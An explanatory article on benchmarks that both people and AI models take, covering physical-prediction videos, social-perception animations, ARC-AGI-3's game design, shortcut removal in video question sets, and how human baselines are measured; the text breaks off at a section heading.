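# Benchmark tasks that humans and AI systems both perform, and where humans still lead

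## What it means to give people and AI systems the same test

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare AI systems. Researchers give most benchmarks only to AI systems, but they also give some to people. When people score higher than a model, the model may lack an ability that people have, or have less of it. These benchmarks mostly test abilities that people don't learn in school, such as seeing that a pile of blocks is about to fall, noticing that one person is getting in another's way, or picking up the rules of a new game by playing it.

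### Two simple items and how to score them

An item is one question, video, puzzle or game in a benchmark. For example, an item might be a short film of a ball rolling toward the edge of a table, with a cup on the floor below. The film stops before the ball leaves the table, and the test taker is asked whether the ball will hit the cup. Someone who flips a coin will get about half of such items right, and so will someone who always says yes, if "yes" is the correct answer half the time. The chance score, which is the score expected from guessing, is therefore 50%, and a score near 50% is no evidence that the test taker understands how balls fall. The human baseline is the score of human participants on the same items, and the gap is the human baseline minus a model's score.

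*Physion* (Bear, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested people and vision models on the same computer-simulated videos of toy blocks, containers and cloth. Participants saw the first second and a half of each video and predicted whether a red object would touch a yellow one by the time everything had come to rest. Half of the videos end in contact, so chance is 50%. People got 71% right. A 2023 survey, *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI*, reports that models scored about 55% to 65% if they represented a scene as a set of separate objects, and about 45% to 55%, roughly chance, if they did not. The gap between people and the better group was therefore between 6 and 16 percentage points in 2021. People missed many items because the videos break off early and some end in a fluke, so a model could match the human score and still be wrong on more than a quarter of the items.

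Other physical items are easier. The Visual Physics Comprehension Test has 100 drawings of a ball above some ramps, and the test-taker predicts which of three buckets the ball will land in. Guessing would be right about a third of the time. Epoch AI's *VPCT* reports that three volunteers each got every drawing right. Their 300 correct answers out of 300 leave little doubt that the task is easy for people like them, though three people is a small sample for most purposes.

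The social counterpart of the ball and the cup is a scene in which one person carries a stack of books toward a closed cupboard and another walks over and stops at the cupboard door. Whether the second person is helping or hindering depends on what the first person wants and on whether the second is opening the door or blocking it. In a film, viewers can tell what people want only from how they move.

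Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, showed 200 participants animations of two simple shapes moving among walls and objects on a flat surface. The participants judged whether the shapes were friendly, neutral or adversarial toward each other, and picked the goal each was pursuing. They were right about the relation 89% of the time and about the goal 78% of the time. The 78% is more impressive, because a random guess would be right about one time in 36 for the goal but one time in three for the relation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025 and the only large commercial model in the study, was less accurate than the participants. SocialGNN, a much smaller neural network trained on these animations, got the relation wrong in every scene where the shapes' goals were to take the same object to different places. This is probably because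 two shapes in a tug-of-war move together, much as two shapes sharing a load do.

### Why researchers look for what people find easy

The best models now score very high on expert-level tests. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. If a person had that score, we would assume they could also predict where a ball will land and tell whether someone is helping or getting in the way. That assumption is safe for people because they develop those abilities years before they learn the mathematics. AI systems may not develop them in the same order, so the simpler abilities have to be tested separately.

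In Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, Greg Kamradt called this uneven profile "spiky intelligence." Kamradt is president of the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a series of puzzle benchmarks. Kamradt contrasted the foundation's puzzles, which people must be able to solve, with the "Ph.D.-plus-plus" problems of other benchmarks.

A model's failures are easier to interpret on tasks that most adults can do without training. If a model fails on a research problem in mathematics, the problem may simply be very hard. Difficulty can't fully explain a failure on a task that most adults can do, so the model must lack something that people have. This could be a piece of knowledge, a way of learning, or just a clear enough view of the screen.

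"Easy" is used loosely here. On ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's second set of puzzles, the average score among 400 people was 66%, and solving every puzzle took the pooled answers of five to ten people. The method is also biased, because researchers who look for tasks that machines fail will find some, without learning how many other everyday tasks machines have mastered or how much the failures matter. The tasks also stop being hard for AI over time. In the foundation's internal testing at the time of Kamradt's interview, no AI had beaten a single level of its new games, ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 put the leading models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic above 97%.

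### From Turing's test to suites of games

The idea of measuring a machine against a person is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a judge hold typed conversations with a person and a machine, and try to tell which was which. Turing's test includes a human for comparison, but it has no fixed items and doesn't measure abilities separately, only whether the machine can pass for a person in conversation. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 argument that a system could produce human-like replies with no genuine thinking behind them. Block's objection applies to later benchmarks too, since they also judge systems by their behaviour.

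Turing also suggested building something like a child's mind and educating it, instead of copying an adult's. On this view, a child's mind starts out much like an empty notebook that experience fills in. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) argued that this picture of children is wrong. Infants already expect objects to persist and stay solid, and they treat other people as having goals. Lake and colleagues called these expectations "start-up software" and thought they explain much of how people learn so quickly.

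They backed this up with two cases in which the scores did not show a difference in how machines and people learn. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the best neural networks had an error rate of 0.2%, very close to that of people, but the training set contained 60,000 images. A person can learn an unfamiliar character from one example, then draw new versions of it and break it into strokes. The other case was Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. A neural network called DQN played it for 924 hours and scored less than a tenth of what a professional gamer scored with about two hours of practice. An improved version eventually reached 83% of the gamer's score, but after two hours of play it was still below 3.5%, compared with about 1.5% for random play.

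A reviewer of the essay objected that the comparison was unfair because the gamer had years of other experience before playing Frostbite and DQN had none. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that this was their point, since people never start from scratch and a machine meant to learn as people do must also bring prior knowledge to new tasks. Their reply works as a research programme, but in making it they concede that slower learning in one game does not by itself prove that a learning method is worse. The objection is weaker for today's large models, which have had an enormous amount of training before they play a new game.

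Later benchmarks follow this essay closely. *Physion* and the animations of moving shapes test the two kinds of start-up software, and suites of games follow on from its use of the game Frostbite. *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapted 100 popular digital games and gave 106 people and seven models two minutes of play per game. The best model reached 8.5% of the median human score. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 but none from late 2026, so the figure describes models from the start of that year. The MIT cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum is an author of the 2016 essay, *Physion*, the moving-shapes study and *AI GameStore*, so the choice of which abilities count as basic owes a lot to one school of cognitive science.

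### What equal and unequal scores can mean

A model is human-level on a benchmark when it scores as high as people do, and human-like when it shows people's pattern of answers, errors and uncertainty. In their paper on benchmarking, Ying and colleagues give the example of a system that solves mathematics problems correctly by methods quite unlike human thinking, which makes it human-level but not necessarily human-like. A model may also score lower than people and still be human-like, if it makes the same mistakes and is uncertain about the same questions.

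In *Physion*, some models received the exact state of every object from the simulator, while the vision models received only the video. The best of the models with simulator data matched human accuracy overall. But each type of scene included some items that reliably fool people, often because objects are close to falling and the less likely outcome happens. On those items, these models' predictions did not correlate with people's. Bear and colleagues suspected that the models simulated the scenes precisely enough to predict even the unlikely outcomes, which a person's rougher forecast would miss.

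Which of the two properties matters depends on what the model is for. Human error patterns are undesirable in a theorem prover, but they matter in a machine that works alongside people, because it has to predict how those people will read a situation, including when they will misread it.

Judging whether an AI system responds like a person requires data from people, and many benchmarks have none. Ying and colleagues gave 117 participants items from nine well-known tests of social and everyday judgment, and their answers matched the official labels only 69.7% of the time on average. On the test of telling supportive remarks from unsupportive ones, agreement was 45%, worse than coin flips. A model with a perfect score on that test would disagree with people more often than not.

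A score may also not reflect the test taker's underlying ability. In 2020, the psychologist Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* applied an old distinction from linguistics to AI. Performance is what a test taker does on a test, while competence is the underlying ability the test is meant to measure. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a performance error but still knows the past tense of "swim". Similarly, infants drop their favourite toys as if they didn't expect them to fall. But they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, so they do expect things to fall, and drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

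Machines, like people, can fail a test because of constraints unrelated to the ability being tested, so Firestone argues that a fair comparison must allow for the constraints on each side. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with one harness (the software that shows a model the task and carries its memory from step to step) and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Scores can also overstate ability when a system uses a shortcut, a way to answer correctly without the ability that the item is supposed to require. Bear and colleagues could not rule out that their vision models, where they beat chance at all, did so through shortcuts in the opening moments of the videos.

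Judging a claim that people lead on a benchmark, or that they no longer do, requires knowing three things. The first is whether the comparison was fair, meaning that the people and the model had comparable information, time, practice and ways of answering. The second is how large the gap is now, for which model and on what date. The third is whether the benchmark measures the capability it is meant to measure, which psychologists call construct validity. For example, a model might predict every collision between simulated toy blocks and still be no help in judging whether a real shelf will hold.

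## Building items that people and models can both attempt

A test builder starts by listing what an item may and must not require of the test taker. For example, an item might show a video of a rolling ball and ask whether it will hit a cup. A person has to read the question and keep watching. A model has to take in the video, often as a few dozen still frames, and give its answer in a form that the scoring program recognises. These are auxiliary demands, things a task requires besides the capability under test. Every item has some, so the builder tries to keep them light for both people and models. This is difficult because a demand that is trivial for a person can make a model fail, and vice versa.

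*CausalVQA* (Foss, Evans and colleagues, 2025) lists the requirements for items in a benchmark about cause and effect in real videos. Items could require an ordinary person's intuitions about objects and actions, but not judgments about what people believe or want. They also had to be impossible to answer from general knowledge without watching the video, easy for untrained people, and cheap to score. However, one of the five question types asks why someone in a video does something, which is hard to separate from asking what they want.

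The team chose 298 videos that people filmed with body-worn cameras while cooking, climbing or playing sports. They left out solo dancing, in which the wearer hardly touches anything. Sixteen hired writers then wrote 3,764 questions with answers and marked the part of the video needed to answer each one.

### What each format costs

Foss and colleagues chose multiple choice, the easiest format to score. Models handle it easily because the answer is text, but people find it less direct. To show which way a climber will move next, a person would point, but one CausalVQA item makes them compare five sentences about zigzags, diagonals and circular motions. Models can also change their answers when the options are reordered. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) put the same options in eight different orders, and the open model Qwen3-VL-8B changed its answer on a median of 37% of items.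 Foss and colleagues guarded against this by writing each item in two versions, with the wrong options reworded and all the options reordered, and giving credit only if a model got both right. People did about equally well on either version.

Good wrong options for multiple-choice questions are hard to write. For a question about a ball player's next move, a vision model first suggested as wrong options that the player would turn left, left and then right, or right and then left. One of these could have been true, so a second model had to rewrite the set. The correct option can also be too easy to spot. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) describes a question from VideoMME, a widely used video benchmark, whose options include "under a car", "in a factory" and "on the back of a Spider-Man who has four robotic arms". The last option is so specific that people can guess it is correct without watching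 the video.

Pairs of possible and impossible videos need much less language. The format, which psychologists call violation of expectation, comes from studies that time how long infants stare. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) describes the counterpart for models that predict video, a surprise score for each frame. A model that has learned real physical principles should give the possible clip a lower score. Adults find the task natural too, but in *IntPhys* (2018), an early benchmark of this kind, they made more errors when the impossible event happened behind another object, probably because they could not attend to everything at once. Some scenes are harder for models to predict than others even when nothing strange happens, so a surprise score means little without a nearly identical clip to compare it with. Builders also need a simulator or careful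 editing, because they cannot film impossible events.

People routinely predict how a clip will continue and can give their prediction in a word, but they can't draw the next five seconds. A video-generating model can, but it may have no way to answer a question. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2026) introduces Physics-IQ, a benchmark that tests whether such models have learned physical laws or only how to make realistic pictures. The main difficulty with this format is scoring. A real clip has one recorded ending even where several were reasonable, and two believable videos of a vase breaking may differ in almost every pixel. The questions can also involve more than physics. In CausalVQA, "what happens next" covers both the path of a ball and the habit of reaching out to catch it.

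Ratings let people express uncertainty that a yes-or-no question doesn't capture, such as a sense that something looks slightly off. Researchers need that information if they want to know whether a model is human-like. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) asked people to rate the plausibility of simulated clips from 1 to 4, after showing each person ten physically possible clips so that nobody would mistake the look of the simulator for a broken law of physics. The models of the time couldn't take in ten videos at once, so the researchers explained the simulator to them in words and asked for a yes or no. They tried several wordings because a model's answer can depend on the wording. People use rating scales differently, so each clip needs several raters and a rule for turning their ratings into a verdict. *IntPhys 2* used three raters and a majority vote.

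In a game, the test taker acts and sees what follows. PHYRE, a set of physics puzzles from 2019, allows one action per attempt. The player places a red ball, the simulation runs by itself, and the attempt succeeds if two objects end up touching. Other games take hundreds of moves, so memory matters more. A person remembers what the last key press did without trying, while a model has only the information its harness passes along. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the harness kept the model's reasoning from move to move and condensed long histories. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's.

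Models have an advantage in games because they can try thousands of moves where a person would give up. Games are also expensive to make and run. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's design paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation set up its own studio to make them, and running one leading model through the full set can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

### Removing shortcuts

Test designers can block a shortcut by building a matched pair, two items that differ in a single event and have opposite correct answers. IntPhys 2 extends this to sets of four clips. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path. With a brick in the way, the ball should hit it and change course, so a clip in which it passes straight through is impossible. With no brick, the ball should roll on, so a clip in which it changes course is impossible. The brick and the change of course each appear in one possible clip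 and one impossible clip, so a test taker must consider both to answer correctly.

*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did the same for timing. In one pair of video clips, a person shakes a cup in the first and holds it still in the second, so a single frame from either looks much the same. Each pair comes with two questions whose answers flip between the clips, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly for both clips. Guessing each answer by coin flip would succeed one time in 16. A model that can't tell the clips apart will give the same answers to both and always fail, even though half of its individual answers are right. Gemini 3 Pro, tested by early 2026, got 76.2% of the individual answers right but only 48.2% of the complete sets.

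A benchmark percentage means little without its scoring rule. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) counts a four-clip scene from IntPhys 2 as correct only if both physically possible clips get higher plausibility scores than both impossible ones. Random scores would pass one scene in six under this rule, compared with one in two if the task were to rank a single possible clip above a single impossible one.

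Matched pairs take work to build. Li and colleagues kept a pair only if two reviewers agreed that the clips matched in everything but the timing, and reviewing 600 pairs took 62 hours. *A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) reached 55,000 questions by using videos from nine existing sources. Pairing also cancels out only the cues that both clips share. If a simulator left a faint flicker wherever it broke a law of physics, a model could learn to look for the flicker. Bordes and colleagues provide a small debugging set in which the same scene appears several times with slightly different clouds or wind, so researchers can see how much such details change a model's score.

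An easier check is to remove the video. Foss and colleagues gave their questions to a text-only model and dropped the ones it got right in both versions, which were about 39% of the total. With five options, random guessing would get both versions right one time in 25, so luck explains only a small part of the 39%.

Song and colleagues tested 115 published video benchmarks more broadly. They first gave models only the answer options, then added the question, then the answers to other items, then a single frame or written captions, and finally the frames in shuffled order. They counted a benchmark as broken when models given one of these inputs scored within five percentage points of Gemini 3.5 Flash with the whole video. Of the 115 benchmarks, 35 broke before any model had seen a frame. These made up 19% of the benchmarks released up to 2024 and 34% of those from 2025 and 2026. The researchers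 suspect the share rose because language models now write or polish many of the questions. Some of the 35 may be too hard rather than answerable without the video, because a benchmark also counts as broken if Gemini 3.5 Flash does little better than chance with the video. The evidence from shuffled frames is clearer. On 51 benchmarks, models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy when the frames were out of order, so most of those questions hardly test the order of events.

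Discarding questions that models can answer can produce a test that is difficult but doesn't show a human lead. Song and colleagues started with about half a million questions and kept the 840 hardest that survived their checks. People got 55.0% of these right. GPT-6 Astra, which could use tools to extract and enlarge frames, got 79.3%. Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the two small models whose correct answers were used to decide which questions to discard, got 9.5%. Questions chosen because small models fail them can be hard because of tiny details, long videos or (probably) some faulty answer keys, and many of these make the questions hard for people too.

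*Diagnosing and Correcting Bias in MLLM for Long Video Understanding* (2026) instead uses the shortcut to design wrong answers. The researchers identify which wrong option looks right to someone who has only the question, or only a short, striking part of the video, and include it among the answer choices. A model that picks this option after receiving the full video has probably taken the shortcut, so the error also gives some information about how the model went wrong.

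PHYRE varies the sizes and positions of objects to make 100 puzzles from each of its 25 templates, so nobody can pass by memorising particular puzzles. But a model may still learn the templates. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* reports that a baseline neural network scored 77% on new puzzles from templates it had trained on and 37% on puzzles from other templates, so testing it only on familiar templates would make it look much more capable.

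Templates can also create shortcuts. VSI-Bench uses templates to ask about the layout of filmed rooms. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench, which also uses templates, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that involve them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that involve one.

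To measure how much such patterns raise scores, Brown and colleagues split a benchmark's questions into five parts, trained a text-only model on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. On VSI-Bench, the model's score rose from 24.7 to 42.7 even though it saw no video. On MMMU, a knowledge-heavy benchmark of questions about images, the score barely rose. Yet GPT-4o answers 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions with the images removed, using knowledge from its training rather than patterns in the test. A builder who only tests models with the images removed will miss the kind of shortcut found in VSI-Bench.

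To repair VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues removed 54% of its questions. A specially trained model's score then fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. They removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, so the pruning changed what the benchmark tests as well as making it cleaner.

### Checking difficulty and keeping items private

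Items that survive these filters may still be ambiguous or wrong. For CausalVQA, human reviewers threw out 53% of the questions left after filtering with a text-only model, mostly because the answer or the marked stretch of video was wrong, or because the question could be answered without the video. Foss and colleagues then gave each version of every remaining question to 15 people who were new to the task. They dropped the 14% of questions where the most common answer differed from the official one, and graded the rest as easy, medium or hard by how many people agreed. Of the original 3,764 questions, 793 reached the main benchmark and another 100 went into a practice set.

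Dropping questions on which the crowd disagrees with the answer key removes many mistakes. It also removes questions that most people get wrong for an interesting reason, such as a physical illusion. This filter suits a benchmark of things people find easy, but it raises the human baseline a little.

The last step is to decide what to publish. Bordes and colleagues released the main part of IntPhys 2 with its answers, but released only the videos for a held-out set of 344 clips. This lets anyone run a model on those clips without seeing the answers, though the protection is weak when the items are easy for people. The majority vote of three raters was correct on 92% of the held-out clips, so a developer could recover most of the answers by paying a few people to judge them.

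### How ARC Prize built ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 went through all of these steps. The foundation wanted to test whether someone can work out an unfamiliar game, without testing eyesight or reflexes. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 possible colours. A player has at most five keys, an undo action and a click on any cell, and many games use only some of these. Nothing changes until the player acts, so a slow thinker is not at a disadvantage. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. In the game ls20, for example, the player moves around a map and has to transform a symbol until it matches another one.

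The games may draw only on core knowledge, which covers what Lake and colleagues call "start-up software" and a basic sense of space and number. Players may need to know that things persist and collide, that a shape can be inside another or symmetrical with it, that objects fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. The designers ruled out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". They also named the games with codes like ls20, because a descriptive name could give away the goal.

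These rules keep out most school knowledge, but the format still depends on cultural knowledge. An adult who has played any video game will expect keys to move something and levels to get harder. Someone who has never played one has to work this out, as does a model that hasn't learned it from text about games.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says human designers made every game by hand. Each game has at least six levels and more than one mechanic, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The first level is a deliberately easy tutorial.

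Each new game also had to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. The studio tested this by comparing the lengths of programs that solve the games. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined, the games were probably too similar. This test is lenient. Suppose each of two games takes a 100-line program, and the two programs share 60 lines. One program for both games needs 140 lines, which is 30% less than 200, so the pair passes. The pair would fail only if the joint program had 100 lines or fewer, making it no longer than the program for one game. The test therefore catches near-copies, but the designers have to notice games that are merely related.

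A game of this kind is a poor test if a player can win by pressing keys at random. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that random search could beat some of the early games in a trial run. The winner of a competition on them, a program called StochasticGoose, learned which actions changed the picture and favoured those. It completed 18 levels in 255,964 actions, which would take a person about 71 hours at one action per second. Human players wanted to undo mistakes and couldn't tell which actions were available, so the foundation removed these auxiliary demands by adding an undo button and a display of the valid actions.

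For the final version, programs played each game at random for up to a million steps, and every level after the tutorial had to remain unbeaten. The studio also mapped the levels as networks of game states linked by actions, which let a program calculate or at least bound the chance that random play wins. The limit was one win in 10,000 tries. The chance for the first level of ls20 is 1 in 355, about 28 times the limit, but the designers accept this because the level is a tutorial.

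A program like StochasticGoose, which searches blindly but not quite at random, may still solve a level that passes this check. The scoring therefore has to compare the number of actions a model takes with the number people take.

The games also couldn't be too hard for people. About ten members of the public tried each game, and it could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter with it. When a game fell short, the designers watched recordings to see where people got stuck, then revised or dropped it. Two out of ten is a low threshold for "easy for humans", though many games comfortably exceeded it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten players solved the public game r11l and six of twelve solved tr87.

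The finished benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. The ARC Prize Foundation uses the semi-private games to test commercial models, which means sending the games to the companies' servers, with some risk of a leak. The fully private games are for its competition, and only a few partners have them. This split follows the foundation's principle that the test taker must not know what the test will be.

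*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles, came with 400 public training tasks meant to expose test takers to all the core knowledge they would need. Public tasks outnumbered private ones by about ten to one. The foundation came to believe that developers, deliberately or not, had trained their models on huge numbers of similar puzzles, and that keeping test items secret is not enough if the public ones closely resemble them. In ARC-AGI-3, the private games outnumber the public ones by more than four to one, are harder, and use many mechanics that don't appear in the public games.

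The foundation also refuses to report scores on the public games. To show why, it released a program that gets 100% on all of them by replaying human players' moves. Outside researchers can't look for shortcuts in 110 of the 135 games because the foundation keeps them secret. They can inspect the other 25, but the foundation made those easier and deliberately unrepresentative of the rest.

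## Testing people

Testing people involves as many decisions as preparing the test items. Researchers have to choose whom to recruit, what to pay and tell them, how much time and how many attempts to allow, and whose answers to exclude. They also have to decide whether to report the group's average, its median, its best score, or only that someone completed the task. These choices can change a human baseline by 10 or 20 points, while some of the disputed gaps between humans and AI are only 2 or 3 points.

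### Who takes part, and under what conditions

Researchers often recruit through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. This is quick and fairly cheap, but some participants click through without reading. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang et al., 2026) included eight attention checks in an experiment on questions about pictures, and none of the 100 online participants it kept had failed more than two. Excluding careless people gives a better estimate of what people can do when they try, but it slightly favors humans in the comparison, because a model's careless answers normally count.

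Kang and colleagues measured how much a human baseline depends on the way people see the items. They took 960 questions from ten benchmarks and cut each to two answer options. Participants saw the picture either for 80 milliseconds, which is generally too short for the eyes to move, or for as long as they liked. They read the question either only after the picture or both before and after it. People were right 66.9% of the time after a glimpse with no question in advance, and 81.0% of the time when they knew the question and could look as long as they liked. The researchers also tested 20 models on the same questions, from small open ones to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a 2026 Google model. Thirteen beat the people who had only a glimpse, and six beat the people who had the question in advance and unlimited time.

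An ordinary baseline study is unlikely to show a picture for only 80 milliseconds, so the 14-point difference is close to a worst case. The order of question and picture is a more realistic concern, because a researcher could choose it without thinking, and it changed accuracy by 5 points with unlimited viewing time. The number of answer options matters even more. When Kang and colleagues restored the original options to 192 questions, most of which had more than two, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points. The models' accuracy fell by about as much, so a change of format preserves the comparison only if it applies to both humans and models.

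Viewing images on a screen can also lower people's scores, because it makes eyesight an auxiliary demand for them rather than for the models. One of the ten benchmarks, V\*, asks about small details in large photographs, and its published human score is 98.95%. Kang and colleagues' participants got 60.6% at best, when guessing would give 50%, probably because they saw each photograph at a fixed size and couldn't zoom in. On one V\* question, 13 of 14 vision-language models were right, compared with at most two of five people in any viewing condition.

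### Which number stands for the group

Epoch AI runs a benchmark based on the card game Earthborne Rangers, in which players can reach up to 21 objectives. The expert baseline is 20, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 all scored far below that in 2026. The expert's score shows that a person can reach 20 objectives, but mastering the game can take dozens of playthroughs of two to four hours each. An average score is a better guide to what an ordinary participant can do. Epoch AI marks both the top and the average participant on its chart, so readers can compare models with either.

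A majority vote usually scores higher than the individual raters. If three raters each judge 83% of a set of video clips correctly and make their mistakes independently, their majority verdict will be right about 92% of the time, which is the published human score on the held-out clips of IntPhys 2. Real raters tend to misjudge the same clips, so the typical rater in that study probably scored between 83% and 92%. A model that scored 90% on those clips would score below the majority vote but might still outscore most of the raters.

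Under the most generous rule, a task counts as solved by humans if at least one person solved it. ARC Prize used a version of this rule when it claimed that people can solve all of ARC-AGI-3.

### The ARC-AGI-3 study

The foundation believes its study of people playing these games is the largest of its kind for an AI benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants, 414 candidate games and 2,893 attempts. A later post by ARC Prize counts 458 participants, possibly because the foundation excluded some sessions.

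Participants came to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90 minutes on a Monday, Wednesday or Friday. They were members of the public with a range of jobs, ages and levels of education, though the foundation did not try to match them to the wider population. Each received $115 to $140 for coming and another $5 for every game solved. Nobody mentioned ARC Prize or AI testing to them. They got the same brief prompt as the models (this is a game and the goal is to win) and a list of the available actions.

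Each person had only one attempt at each game and had never seen it before. The benchmark is meant to measure how people learn something new, and a second attempt would partly measure memory. Players could restart the level they were on but couldn't return to finished levels. After 20 minutes the staff asked players to wrap up, and after 30 minutes the attempt ended.

The median attempt took 7.4 minutes, with medians of 8.1 for successful attempts and 5.9 for unsuccessful ones. At least half of the failures therefore ended about 14 minutes or more before the player would have been asked to stop, and most of these players probably gave up. A failed attempt can reflect boredom or a decision to try an easier game, as well as an inability to work out the game. The payment scheme encouraged players to give up on hard games, since an easy game earned the same $5.

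A few participants took this to an extreme and raced through the games, dropping the difficult ones. The foundation excluded their sessions and attributed the behaviour to a misunderstanding of the incentive, although it seems to have been a reasonable response to it. The foundation also counted a play session as an attempt only if it had more than 30 actions. Both rules mostly remove failures, so they raise the human success rate by an unknown amount. That amount may not be trivial, because participants got through about nine games per session on average, while the 2,893 attempts by 486 people average only about six each.

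### What "humans score 100%" means

The 100% means that, for each game, at least two of the ten or so people who tried it completed every level. It is not any one person's score, since nobody played more than a small fraction of the benchmark's 135 games.

For the 25 public games, ARC Prize published the number of attempts and successes, and these give a very different impression. Of 342 attempts, 145 succeeded, or about 42%. The success rate ranged from 2 of 14 players on the game bp35 to 10 of 10 on r11l. Four reasonable rules for summarising the same attempts give four human baselines:

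| Rule | Result on the 25 public games |
|---|---|
| At least two people solved the game | 25 of 25 games (100%) |
| Success rate of each game, averaged over games | 45% |
| Successful attempts as a share of all attempts | 42% |
| More than half of the players solved the game | 6 of 25 games (24%) |

The second and third figures differ mainly because one game, lp85, had 54 players and a low success rate. All four figures are probably too high for the private games, which the designers made harder.

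A success rate for whole games is harsh because a player who fails only the last level counts as a failure. Two of 14 players finished bp35, but the top ten all completed at least six of its nine levels. People would score well above 42% if the measure were the average share of levels completed.

The foundation also used these players' results to decide which games to keep, which makes some games look easier than they are. Suppose only one person in ten can solve a game. With ten testers per game, about 26% of such games would pass because two or more testers solved them. With 414 candidates, a few very hard games could easily have passed because two players were unusually good or lucky.

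The choice of human baseline now affects who is ahead, which it did not in March 2026, when the best models scored below 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the less favourable of its two harnesses, 37 points below the human baseline of 100% but well above the baseline of 42%. Neither comparison is quite valid, because the model's score comes from different games and includes a penalty for wasted moves. Still, a claim that people led GPT-6 Astra under that harness would have to mean people collectively, with each game credited to whoever was good at it.

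A similar filter applies to the number of moves. ARC Prize compares a model's move count on each level with that of the median player who completed it (originally the second-best), so the baseline excludes everyone who got stuck. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than this baseline on 96% of levels.

### When people disagree with the answer key

Many social questions, unlike games, can be scored only against a label that somebody wrote, and people may not agree with it. In the study by Ying and colleagues, the 117 participants matched the official answers only 69.7% of the time. The researchers drew 30 items at random from each of the nine benchmarks, covering subjects such as irony, dark humour, moral permissibility and what characters in a story believe. They paid people on Prolific $15 an hour and collected 2,685 responses, or about ten per item.

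Agreement was highest, at 88%, on a set of simple ethical questions, and between 68% and 73% on several others. It was only 45% on the two-choice test of supportive and unsupportive remarks. One item in that test is the sentence "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." Its official label is "unsupportive", but participants gave it an average of 69 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is definitely supportive. Whoever wrote the label may have known the conversation the sentence came from, but participants and models are given only the sentence.

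Measuring human performance instead of assuming it can reverse a gap. Suppose a model averages 80% across the nine tests. If the builder assumes that people would get everyday judgments like these right every time, the model appears to be 20 points behind, but it is 10 points ahead of the measured human baseline of 70%. That lead wouldn't establish that the model has better social judgment than people, because it may have learned the labellers' habits from similar data. Where the model agrees with the label and most people don't, the label may be wrong.

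The 69.7% figure should not be applied to benchmarks in general. Ying and colleagues chose tests of subjective matters because they expected labels to be weakest there. Participants also rated each option with a slider instead of picking one, so the researchers had to convert intermediate ratings into right or wrong answers. When a question has an objective answer, such as where a ball lands, low human accuracy means that people are wrong.

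Ying and colleagues make five recommendations for benchmarks meant to test whether a system is human-like. The first is to collect answers from many people and use those as the standard. The second is to keep the full distribution of answers, because a majority vote discards minority answers. If 60% of people find a remark ironic, a human-like model, or a set of its runs, should split in about the same way.

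The third is to ask each person for a graded judgment and a confidence rating. The paper illustrates this with The Dress, a photograph in which different people see different pairs of colours. Pooling their answers makes people look uncertain, though almost everyone is sure of what they see. In the paper's own data, many participants gave middling ratings with high confidence. They weren't torn between two answers, and a forced yes or no would have misrepresented their judgments.

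The other two recommendations, which concern the items, are to start with a theory of the ability and its parts and to use richer tasks, including ambiguous ones. Including ambiguous items conflicts with filters like the one used for CausalVQA, which remove the items that would best show whether a model is unsure where people are unsure. Ying and colleagues accept that their advice may not suit benchmarks with other aims, such as ARC-AGI.

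### How uncertain a small baseline is

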